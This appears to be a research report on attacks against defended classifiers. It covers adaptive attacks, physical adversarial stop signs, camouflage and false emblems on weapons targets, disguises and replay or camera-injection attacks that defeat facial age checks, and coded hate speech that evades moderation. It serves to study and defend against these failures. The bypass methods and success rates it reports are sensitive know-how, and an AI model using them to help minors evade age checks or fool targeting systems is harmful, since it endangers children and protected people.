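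*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes its defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking whose newest entries date from 2024. The table compares the most robust classifier on each of three image collections with the best ordinary classifier.

| Collection | ε | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images | Most robust classifier, unaltered images | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
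| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Some of the accuracy gap on unaltered images arises because the ordinary classifiers have better designs. When Bunzel compared defended networks only with ordinary ones of the same design, the defended networks were still 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the test.

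Whether the defense is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary images depends on how common attacks are. Even if the best ordinary ImageNet classifier got every attacked image wrong, the most robust one would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 16% of images were attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between two other classifiers, with a break-even point of 7.1%. An army might accept more errors overall to prevent a rare disaster, but it should also count the ambulances that the defended classifier would miss when there is no attack.

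### When the attacker knows the defense

Testing a classifier against a weak attack can overstate its robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one ImageNet classifier that scored 55.6% against projected gradient descent and 53.1% against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The gap is often larger. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, most were over ten points less accurate than originally reported.

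AutoAttack can also give too high a figure. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it must beat. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive attack on a defense that adds a dummy class for every real class. A vehicle classifier with this defense would have both an "ambulance" class and a "dummy ambulance" class. Training teaches it to put attacked pictures of ambulances in the dummy class, and the system then converts that answer to "ambulance". A standard attack pushes the picture away from "ambulance", but often into the dummy class, so the final answer is still correct.

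Yu and colleagues designed an attack that pushed images away from both classes at once. It reduced the same defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.5%, compared with 58.6% under AutoAttack. They tested three versions of the defense on two image datasets, and accuracy dropped by at least ten points in all six cases. Evaluations of an exemption classifier therefore have to include attacks designed for its particular defense.

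Protection against one set of changes to an input may not extend to another. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When only the most damaging attack on each image was counted, the models did worse than random guessing.

### What a certificate guarantees

A *certified defense* uses a proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer, rather than a search for attacks. The proof is short for the linear classifier. With ε = 0.03, an attacker can move the score by at most 6, so any image that scores above 6 or below −6 is safe. The truck is not safe because its score of −3 falls between those limits.

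Neural networks need other methods. In *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, produce that answer, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the designer chooses.

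With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is about 0.32. If a change is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, the certificate covers up to 0.0032 per pixel, roughly a tenth of what the attacker used on the truck. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each makes a change of size 10, about 30 times the limit, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels a disguised truck an ambulance, the certificate means small changes to the input won't correct the mistake.

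### The dispute over stop signs

An attacker in the field usually can't edit the camera's pixels and has to change the object instead. The camera then records the object from changing distances and angles and in different light. Printers reproduce a pattern's colors imperfectly, and the camera's sensor may not register a very faint pattern at all.

Eykholt and colleagues searched for one pattern that would fool a classifier on average across many photographs and simulated views of a stop sign. Their black and white stickers looked like ordinary graffiti. The classifier mistook the altered sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

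The researchers cropped each picture to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifier didn't have to find the sign. A car needs a *detector*, which searches the whole scene, draws boxes around objects and labels them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

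Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. Tight cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern was tested under easier conditions than it would have met on the road. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position inside them varies. Detectors also work with more pixels than the cropped images had, and can use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

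Such objects appeared within months, some of them from Lu's own group. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that December, and *ShapeShifter* (2018) reported stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN, though a person would probably notice the changes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their own method to detectors. Outdoors, a poster over the sign made YOLO miss it in 72.5% of video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster was designed for YOLO but also worked on Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames. In a preliminary test, stickers made a detector report stop signs that weren't there.

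Lu and colleagues were right about the original signs, and their distinction between classifiers and detectors still matters, but the later experiments undercut their broader reassurance. Galliott and Scholz relied on this dispute when they argued that laboratory results overstate the danger to weapons. The later experiments weaken that argument but don't settle it, because a detector is only one part of a vehicle or a weapon.

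*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car, but attacks did much worse in a larger test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands against published methods for hiding signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But a few attacks worked every time on one function of one car, and an enemy who finds an attack that reliable against a weapon can use it against every weapon of the same model.

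Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory, because these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. Hiding a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas faking one has to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, all independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout, while an attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so the real contrast would be smaller.

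A weapon that aborts the first time it detects an emblem has the same kind of memory. This makes emblems hard to conceal and easy to spoof, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for single photographs. Designers could require detections in several frames before the weapon aborts, which would make spoofing harder but also make the weapon more likely to miss a real emblem.

Published work on military camouflage is further from field conditions. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) placed computed patches on pictures of aircraft and cut a detector's score from 99.99 to 6.71 out of 100. A plain white patch cut it to 68.64. They used five pictures, made a separate patch for each and printed none of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch painted on a real aircraft would fool a detector in flight.

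### Adversaries who don't mind being seen

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defenses assumes constraints that no real attacker works under. In the standard setup, the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and can change it only slightly. Real attackers choose what to start from, and many don't care whether the change is noticeable. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

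Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what each must preserve. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A person on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that guards won't find suspicious. A thief alone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers had to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none.

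Researchers reduced the accuracy of what was then the best defense for recognizing handwritten digits under the standard rules to zero by altering only the background, leaving the digit perfectly legible. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically after about six tries and without any knowledge of the classifier. An attacker may not have to alter anything, because a system that errs on 2% of ordinary images will eventually err on one of the attacker's. Defenses that reduce accuracy on ordinary images make this easier.

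Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagrees. He thinks the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other systems. Calculated changes meet all three conditions, which is a good reason to take them seriously even if attackers have cruder options.

Zhang and colleagues may offer the missing example, an attack that works better when people don't notice anything odd about the image. When someone asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine, a faint change to the photograph can make the chatbot call a real event fake. In tests with eight photographs of historical events, this succeeded in 37.5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. The change still doesn't have to be perfectly invisible, and Zhang and colleagues admit that attentive viewers could spot some of theirs.

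Their results on content moderation fit Gilmer's argument better. Two commercial filters passed all 100 altered versions of explicit images they had previously flagged. But people who post such images want viewers to recognize the content and have little reason to hide that they altered it. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) accordingly tests moderation services with simple transformations not tuned to the service, which, according to its subtitle, "break" modern moderation.

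For protected categories, how subtle a manipulation must be depends on who besides the classifier will see it. If only machines observe a convoy at dusk, its crews can paint any pattern on their trucks. But if an officer also checks the video, a calculated pattern on an otherwise unmarked truck is a poor choice, because the officer will recognize it as an ordinary truck. The bags in Kwik's village market have to look harmless to the villagers who carry them, but they don't have to match any other bag.

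### Reading a false sign correctly

An army that wants a weapon to spare an armed truck could alter the image slightly, disguise the truck, or put a proper red cross on it. Engineers should distinguish between these methods, as the law does.

| | Faint calculated change | Ordinary disguise | Genuine emblem on an armed truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the image shows | A truck | Something resembling an ambulance | A vehicle with a red cross |
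| What goes wrong | The classifier misreads the image | The classifier mistakes a likeness for the real thing | The classifier reads the emblem correctly, but the vehicle isn't medical |
| Would a person looking at the image be deceived? | No | Perhaps | Yes, if nothing else looks wrong |
| Does adversarial training help? | Yes, within the allowed set | Only if training covered similar disguises | No |

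A faint change to an image can fool a classifier because the classifier sees images differently from people, and better training can reduce that difference. Disguises are more varied, from false canvas on a truck to a teenager's makeup at an age check. Engineers can add known disguises to the training set, but a good enough disguise leaves nothing in the image for the classifier to learn from.

A classifier can correctly detect a genuine emblem on an armed truck and still mistake the truck for an ambulance. Suppose 100 ambulances and 50 armed trucks carry the same cross and look identical to the camera. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same image must label all 150 vehicles as protected or none of them. If developers label the trucks correctly and include them in training, the best score the classifier can give each vehicle is a 67% probability (100/150) of being an ambulance.

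Adversarial training can't improve on this, because the attacker doesn't need to change the image. The inner maximization searches for a worse version of x, but here an ambulance and a truck both produce the same unmodified x. A more robust classifier could even do harm, because it would also detect the crosses on impostors more reliably. In the earlier truck example, a similar upgrade drew in 250 more impostors.

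An infrared camera might reveal a warm gun barrel under the canvas. This would give the classifier new evidence rather than make it better at reading the cross, and the enemy could insulate the barrel. If the enemy has captured a real ambulance and filled it with fighters, the vehicle and its emblem are both genuine, so someone has to find out who is inside.

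## Recognizing minors who disguise their age

A website can't check a visitor's age directly, so it has to infer it from a face, a document or the way the account is used. When it misses a minor's exemption, the minor has often hidden their age on purpose, because many minors want to pass for adults.

### From a face to an age

In facial age estimation, a program finds the face in a picture and crops the picture around it. A neural network trained on faces of known age then estimates how old the person is. Some networks output one number. Others assign a probability to each possible age, and the program takes the weighted average, so a face with a 50% probability of being 16, 30% of being 18 and 20% of being 22 gets an estimate of 17.8. A website can also send the picture to a general-purpose AI model and ask how old the person looks. The site then treats the person as old enough if the estimate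 f(x) is at least a threshold τ, without needing to know who the person is.

Suppose that age-estimation errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, which makes the average error about 2.4 years. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* gives a similar figure, 2.5 years, as the best result for teenagers when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its tests in May 2024. With a threshold of 18, 37% of seventeen-year-olds would pass as adults. Operators can reduce this by setting the threshold above the legal age. At 25, only 0.4% of seventeen-year-olds would pass, but 95% of twenty-year-olds would fail and need another way to prove their age. NIST's running report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), therefore scores a check's "ineffectiveness"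 and "inconvenience" separately.

Age-estimation programs are improving. In May 2024, the best one wrongly passed 4.7% of minors at an age threshold of 25. By May 2026, the lowest rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

The estimate also depends on the picture. When NIST ran several programs on a phone video of a 58-year-old, the estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame. A seventeen-year-old with a 37% chance of passing each time would have a 75% chance of passing at least once in three tries if the tries were independent. They aren't fully independent, because a program that overestimates someone's age in one picture will often do so in the next. Still, allowing unlimited retries makes it easier for minors to pass.

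### Checking for a live face

A minor can also show the camera somebody else's face. In a *presentation attack*, someone presents a disguise, an image or a recording in place of a real, live face. Age-check companies add a second classifier to check that a live person is in front of the camera. It may look for skin texture, blinking and other small movements, or for the patterns that appear when a camera films a screen. Some systems ask the person to turn their head or change expression. Others flash colors in random order and check that the face reflects them. Because software can also replace the camera's signal before it reaches the check, some companies look for signs that the device isn't an ordinary phone.

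Spoofing detectors built for face recognition don't transfer easily to age checks. Someone unlocking a stolen phone has to imitate its owner, but any adult face will do at an age check, including one that belongs to no real person. In *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, Korshunov, George and colleagues displayed 3,504 face photographs on a tablet and filmed them with three phones. Age estimation worked almost as well on the filmed pictures as on the originals, so the estimates gave no sign of an attack. Two detectors with average error rates between 2% and 20% on a standard face-recognition test had error rates above 34% on these pictures, often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the failure may be because the genuine pictures came from the internet and weren't live selfies. The detectors' training data also contained almost no children.

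Even a perfect test for a live face would pass a child with a drawn-on moustache, because the face is live. The system also has to recognize that the moustache is fake or estimate the child's age correctly despite it.

### Predicting age from behavior

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. This first step uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age, but no picture. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics that the user talks about. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of method age inference and treats it separately from age estimation.

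If the model predicts that a user is a minor, OpenAI limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. It applies the same limits when the model isn't confident or lacks information, which makes sense if missing a minor is much worse than temporarily restricting an adult. Predictions can change, and a user whose account moves from the adult version to the teen version gets an email and a prompt. Adults can appeal with a live selfie or a government ID through Persona, an identity-checking company, which deletes the images within seven days.

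To fool the model, a teenager would have to keep up an adult's schedule and interests for weeks. But a teenager the model has correctly classified as a minor can appeal and override weeks of evidence with a disguise that works for a single selfie. OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once its user has verified it, so it won't catch the mistake from later behavior. Requiring an ID as well, as Persona may do in Italy, makes such an appeal harder to fake. OpenAI's descriptions don't include error rates for the predictions or the appeals, so outsiders can't calculate how many minors get through.

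### Simulated beards and makeup

NIST's accuracy figures come from people who aren't trying to fool the software. To test disguises directly, researchers would have to disguise real children and help them pass as adults. In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) simulated the disguises instead. They collected 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21, including 168 minors, and used an AI image editor to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles, both separately and in combination. Five specialized age estimators and three general-purpose AI models then classified the pictures using a threshold of 18.

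The researchers measured an *attack conversion rate*. If x is an original picture and x′ is the altered version, the rate is

ACR = (number of pictures with f(x) < 18 and f(x′) ≥ 18) / (number of pictures with f(x) < 18).

The beard alone moved the age estimate from minor to adult in 28% to 69% of pictures, depending on the model. All four changes together did so in 59% to 83% of pictures and raised the average estimate by 7.7 years. Fifteen- to seventeen-year-olds were the easiest to pass off as adults because their estimates were already close to 18.

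A higher threshold is much less effective when minors use such a disguise. In the bell-curve example, if the disguise raised every age estimate by 7.7 years, 46% of seventeen-year-olds would pass a threshold of 25, compared with 0.4% without it.

The result for makeup is harder to interpret because makeup converted 29% to 49% of pictures but barely changed the average estimate. Shen and colleagues conclude that makeup mainly affects people whose estimates are just below 18. Random variation from the editing could produce the same pattern. If 100 faces have an estimate of 17 and editing moves each estimate two years up or down at random, the average will stay around 17 while about 50 faces cross the threshold. Running the faces through the editor without adding makeup would help separate the two explanations. Some of the beard's conversions may be random too, but the beard clearly had an effect,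 since it raised the average estimate by 3.6 years.

The conversion rate leaves out minors who pass as adults without any disguise. One older model classified only 57 of the 329 people as minors, so it mistook at least 111 of the 168 real minors for adults before anyone altered their pictures.

The general-purpose models did slightly better than the specialized ones against the combined disguise, with conversion rates of 59% to 71% compared with 63% to 83%. But Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* that general-purpose models sometimes recognize a celebrity and recall an age instead of estimating it from the face, which makes their estimates look stable when the picture changes. This may have affected the comparison because some of Shen and colleagues' pictures came from celebrity collections, though Imgrund and colleagues did not find the extra stability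 in every such collection.

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests cruder disguises, like those a child could draw with a marker or cosmetics. It evaluates seven models on three collections of photographs, using a threshold of 13, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook. Among children a model first classified correctly, the *flip rate* is the share it classified as 13 or over after the change. The table shows averages across all models and collections for simple drawn overlays and for photorealistic edits.

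| Disguise | Flip rate, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% |

Drawn stubble flipped up to 61% of children for the model MiVOLO but no more than 7.3% for LLaVA-1.6. In one collection, stubble flipped an average of 24% of Indian children and 14% of East Asian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for every disguise, including eye makeup, which flipped 4.8% of girls and 2.4% of boys. The children in that collection were three to nine years old, so these differences may not be the same among teenagers.

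Light retraining can weaken a model's learned shortcut of treating stubble as strong evidence of adulthood. Sarridis and colleagues left each network unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features it extracts from a face, with altered pictures making up only 1% of the underage examples. After ordinary training with MiVOLO's features, stubble still changed the prediction from minor to adult for about 34% of children. A method that gives more weight to unusual groups of examples cut this to 3.7%.

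That is a large improvement, but the researchers tested the classifier on the same four disguises they had trained it on, so it might fail on a new one. They also measured its performance only on children under 13. A classifier that had started labeling too many people as under 13 would also have scored well, while locking out real teenagers.

Neither study put a disguise on a real person or tested a complete age check. Real makeup looks different as the light and angle change, and a system that records several seconds of video might detect a false beard. Sarridis and colleagues add that platforms can combine the age estimate with other signals, such as account activity, which might outweigh an error in the estimate. The experiments are good evidence that age estimators are easy to mislead, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many disguised teenagers get onto a website.

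### Tests on adult websites

In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested age checks that were already in use. They visited 154 popular pornographic websites from Italy, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The sites used 15 outside companies to check age, ten of which offered to estimate it from a selfie. None offered a national digital identity, which can prove age without a face. The researchers tried to pass the selfie checks with artificial or recorded faces, and counted a combination of media and method as successful if it worked within three attempts.

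Showing the face on a second screen worked against five of the ten companies. Running the check on a simulated phone with an artificial camera signal worked against nine, and replacing the camera signal on a real phone worked against seven. Every company failed at least once. Nine accepted video altered with face filters, while only four accepted still images.

Two limits make the result for filters less alarming. With five of those nine companies, filters worked only when the researchers controlled the camera signal, which takes more technical skill than holding up a screen. The testers were also adults, so they showed that the checks accept filtered video, but not that a filter would make a 14-year-old look 18.

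Minors often wouldn't have to fool an age estimator. Of the 154 sites, 69 had an age check for visitors from the UK, 38 for visitors from France, seven for Germany and four for Italy. Only three did anything to stop visitors from avoiding a check by appearing to be in another country. Of the eight companies that accepted photographs of identity documents, four approved obvious fakes.

Lavermicocca and colleagues call the system "compliance theater". Whether that is fair depends partly on what a check is meant to prevent. Lueks and colleagues explain that under the European Commission's guidelines, a method is ineffective if people can bypass it easily, but its robustness depends on the abilities of the minors concerned. By that standard, accepting a face on a second screen is a more serious failure than accepting a signal from a simulated phone, at least until teenagers can buy the harder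 attack as a service.

The researchers reported their findings to 37 companies and other organizations before publication. Twelve acknowledged the report and said they were fixing the problems or planned to. Two age-check companies and one website later discussed improvements with the researchers.

### What children say they do

Surveys suggest that most children who get around age checks don't disguise their faces. *The Online Safety Act*, a 2026 report by the British child-safety organization Internet Matters, found that 32% of children had bypassed a check. The survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bypassing took place over two months. The most common method was a false birth date, used by 13% of children, followed by someone else's login (9%) and someone else's device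 (8%). Parents were often involved, and 17% had actively helped.

Euronews (2026) reports that a mother caught her twelve-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the age check verified him as 15. A drawn moustache was the weakest disguise in Sarridis and colleagues' tests, but a twelve-year-old may need only a small change in the estimate to pass for 13.

AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies, argues in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that a site that only asks for a birth date has no real age check, so a false date is not a failure of the technology. It adds that the stories about drawn facial hair came only from focus groups, which Internet Matters confirmed. Both points are fair. AVPA is less convincing when it blames successful disguises on poor deployment and expects good liveness detection to stop a drawn moustache. A liveness test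 looks for a live person, and a child with a drawn moustache is still a live person. All ten companies in Lavermicocca and colleagues' tests also had weaknesses in their face checks. Ricardo Amper, whose company Incode sells such checks, told Gioino that the technology has to be trained to recognize fraud, including altered faces.

A larger survey, commissioned by the UK government, supports AVPA's view that disguises are rare. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, of whom 39% had got around a check at least once. About 24% of all the children surveyed had done so by posing as someone else. Of those, 45% had given a false birth date and 6% (about 1.4% of all the children surveyed) had used altered images or disguises.

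However, only 26% of the children had ever come across a facial age check, so most had no reason to try a disguise. More will have a reason as websites replace birth-date boxes with facial age checks. Others may go to sites without age checks, where a more accurate age estimator can't help them. In the survey, 37% said they had already chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check.

### Adults who pose as children

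An adult may want to look younger to enter a space reserved for children. Korshunov and colleagues list adults who pretend to be children in video games among the problems that age checks are supposed to solve. Admitting such an adult is a false exemption. Facial age estimation is already spreading to places where people meet. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported in January 2026 that Minecraft would use it to control access to its chat.

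There is much less evidence about adults posing as children than about children posing as adults. Holyrood's *Over half of children experience harmful content online* reports that, in the BMG survey, just under a sixth of children had been in contact with an unknown adult or had received a request for personal information in the previous three months. That figure doesn't show how many of the adults lied about their age. Among children who had bypassed an age check and had heard from an unknown adult, 29% said the contact happened only after they bypassed a check. Those children may have entered spaces where adults were allowed, so the adults would have had no need to lie.

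None of the three 2026 studies tried to make an adult look younger. Korshunov and colleagues note that image filters can lower a person's apparent age as well as raise it, so liveness tests matter in children's spaces too. Even without disguises, young adults are hard to tell from teenagers. ROC (2024), a company that sells age estimation, explains that NIST counts how many 17- to 22-year-olds a program estimates to be between 13 and 16. Programs also often place real teenagers outside that range. In 2024, one leading program placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in it, along with 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

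The average error of an age-estimation program doesn't show whether it is safe to use for adult sites or children's spaces. A program that adds three years to everyone's age has the same average error as one that subtracts three, but the first lets minors into adult sites and the second lets adults into children's spaces. In a letter to NIST, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for a measure of the direction of errors.

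Suppose a platform cautiously treats everyone with an estimated age under 25 as a minor, and uses the same rule to decide who may enter a children's chat room. The table compares this rule with one that admits only people with an estimated age under 14, assuming the same bell-curve errors as before and no disguises.

| True age | Enters the adult site (estimate 25 or over) | Enters the chat room if the limit is 25 | Enters the chat room if the limit is 14 |
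|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 15 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 17 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

The threshold of 25 keeps nearly all minors off the adult site but lets 95% of twenty-year-olds into the children's chat room. Lowering the threshold to 14 keeps almost all adults out of the chat room but also excludes a quarter of twelve-year-olds and most fifteen-year-olds.

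To be cautious, the adult site and the chat room need different thresholds because a different error is more harmful in each. The adult site matches the earlier example with M = 20 and F = 1, so it should keep out a visitor with a 4.8% chance of being a minor. In the chat room, admitting an adult may be 20 times as bad as turning away a child. With M = 1 and F = 20, the room should admit a visitor only if the probability of being a minor is at least 95.2%. Both should therefore turn away someone with a 50% chance of being a minor.

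A platform that stores only the label "minor" or "adult" can't follow both rules. It has to record separately whether it has good evidence that a user is an adult and whether it has good evidence that the user is a child. For many users near the boundary, it will have neither. OpenAI's default avoids this conflict because its teen version mainly restricts content, so an adult gains little from being placed in it.

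An adult can also get into a children's space by taking over an account after a real child has passed the check. More accurate face analysis at that check would not have prevented this, because the estimate was correct. AVPA suggests repeating the check regularly and monitoring activity for signs that the user's age no longer matches the account.

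## Exempt content and claimed roles online

Platforms also have to recognize protected kinds of content. Most large platforms ban gore, nudity and slurs but make exceptions for news, education, medicine, art, satire and *counter-speech*, which challenges hatred and often quotes it. The same recording can be educational or gratuitous depending on the words around it, and the person who posts it usually chooses those words.

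### How platforms write exemptions

YouTube first checks whether an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic video breaks a rule and, if so, whether it has enough context to stay up anyway. The same surgery footage with open wounds is more likely to stay up if the video explains what the operation is and why it is taking place than if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, writes its exemptions into each rule. Its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy bans images of visible female nipples "except in a breastfeeding or act of protest context", but also allows them with a warning label in posts about health. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy lets people repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use it about themselves, but they must make their intention clear; otherwise, Meta says, "we may remove content."

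A classifier that receives only the surgery footage can't determine whether the footage is exempt, just as one that receives only images of red crosses can't distinguish ambulances from armed trucks bearing the same emblem. The footage classifier needs another marker, usually a title, caption or narration that the poster supplies and can fake with almost no effort.

YouTube's policy makes faking somewhat harder. Context in a channel description or a comment may not count, because viewers don't always see it. For hate speech, graphic violence and other high-risk material, the context must be in the video or audio, so that it stays with the clip if another site embeds it. Saying "Don't try this at home" may not be enough without an explanation of the danger. Some material may stay banned whatever the context, including bomb-making instructions and footage of a deadly attack filmed by the attacker,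 so an adversary would gain nothing by faking the context. In the earlier formula, F is so large for this material that almost no level of confidence would justify an exemption.

The policies also treat doubtful cases differently. Meta's rule on slurs favors removal, while Storyboard18's *YouTube loosens content moderation rules, citing 'public interest'* reports that YouTube tells moderators to escalate a video, not delete it, if its value as free expression may outweigh the risk of harm. Meta also exempts individual newsworthy posts. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* gives the example of a video of alleged police brutality in Colombia with a slur audible in the background. Meta documented only 69 such allowances in the year to June 2023, too few to correct many of a filter's mistakes.

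### Hiding the content or faking the context

YouTube's two steps can fail separately. A poster can get past the first step by disguising banned material with coded words or an altered image. A poster can get past the second by leaving the material recognizable but adding a false exempt context, such as a news banner on a propaganda clip. Only the false context is spoofing, like the sunglasses in Kwik's example, while the disguise works more like the fabric pattern.

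A better detector of banned material helps when people disguise the material, but not when they claim a false context to get it exempted. Then the platform has already recognized the material and has to judge whether the claimed context is true.

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 moderation systems on 4,745 openly hateful posts and on reworded versions that argue for the same conclusion in reasonable-sounding language. On average, the systems detected 76.8% of the originals and 43.5% of the basic rewordings. Detection fell to 32.9% when a coded term replaced the name of the target group, and to 21.2% for the most veiled versions. GPT5-mini did best on these, detecting just under half.

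Some of this drop comes from the posts rather than the systems. At least two of three trained annotators found soft hate in only 64% of a sample of the most veiled versions. The test also contains no harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

Su and colleagues also gave three of the models the unstated premise that links a post to its hostile conclusion. One model's detection rate on the most veiled posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that models miss such posts mainly because they don't infer the premise themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the added premise can itself be an openly hostile claim about the group, which makes the post much easier to classify.

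Platforms often respond to coded language by adding words to a list, but the words keep changing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a comment that Meta's automated system had removed for containing the Kenyan term "tugeges". The Board found that the word could have qualified as a slur during Kenya's 2022 elections, but that its use had quickly changed. Meta added the word to its list in January 2024 and removed it in July 2025, after the Board asked about it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models have a similar weakness, because they learn from past language but must judge how people use words now.

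### What an account's history adds

Suppose 1,000 clips of a knee replacement carry the same caption, "For medical students". Teachers posted 600 of them, and accounts that collect gore posted the other 400. A classifier that sees only the post has to treat all 1,000 alike. If removing a teacher's clip is as bad as leaving up a gore account's clip, the classifier should leave them all up, because teachers posted 60% of them.

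A second classifier also uses each account's earlier posts. Suppose 90% of the teachers and 5% of the gore accounts have a record of medical posts. Of the 560 clips from accounts with such a record, 540 (96%) are genuine. Of the remaining 440, only 60 (14%) are genuine. The classifier therefore leaves up the clips from accounts with a medical record and removes the rest.

| | Sees only the post | Also sees the history |
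|---|---|---|
| Teaching clips removed (missed exemptions) | 0 | 60 |
| Gore clips left up (false exemptions) | 400 | 20 |
| Total errors | 400 | 80 |

Checking account history prevents most of the errors, but the 60 remaining errors against teachers all affect people without a record, such as a surgeon posting for the first time. If removing a teaching clip were more than about six times as bad as leaving up a gore clip, the platform should leave everything up, even when the account has no record. Gore accounts could also adapt by posting lectures for a few months or buying an established account. Both are harder than typing a caption, so fewer would try.

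Whether a classifier should consider an account's history depends on the rule. Meta's policy on slurs depends on what the speaker intended, and past posts are evidence of that. YouTube's policy mostly concerns what viewers will see and hear. If an account that usually posts gore uploads a properly narrated video of an operation, the video may be educational whatever the motive, and a classifier that relies on the account's history would wrongly remove it.

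### Testing with near-identical pairs

HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, checks whether a classifier can tell hateful sentences from permitted ones that closely resemble them. It has 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. For example, it includes hateful statements and sentences that quote such statements to condemn them. A classifier that reacts only to hostile words will get the quotations wrong, even if its overall accuracy is high.

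Early language models did badly on quotations. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The model also misclassified 71% of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use positively about themselves.

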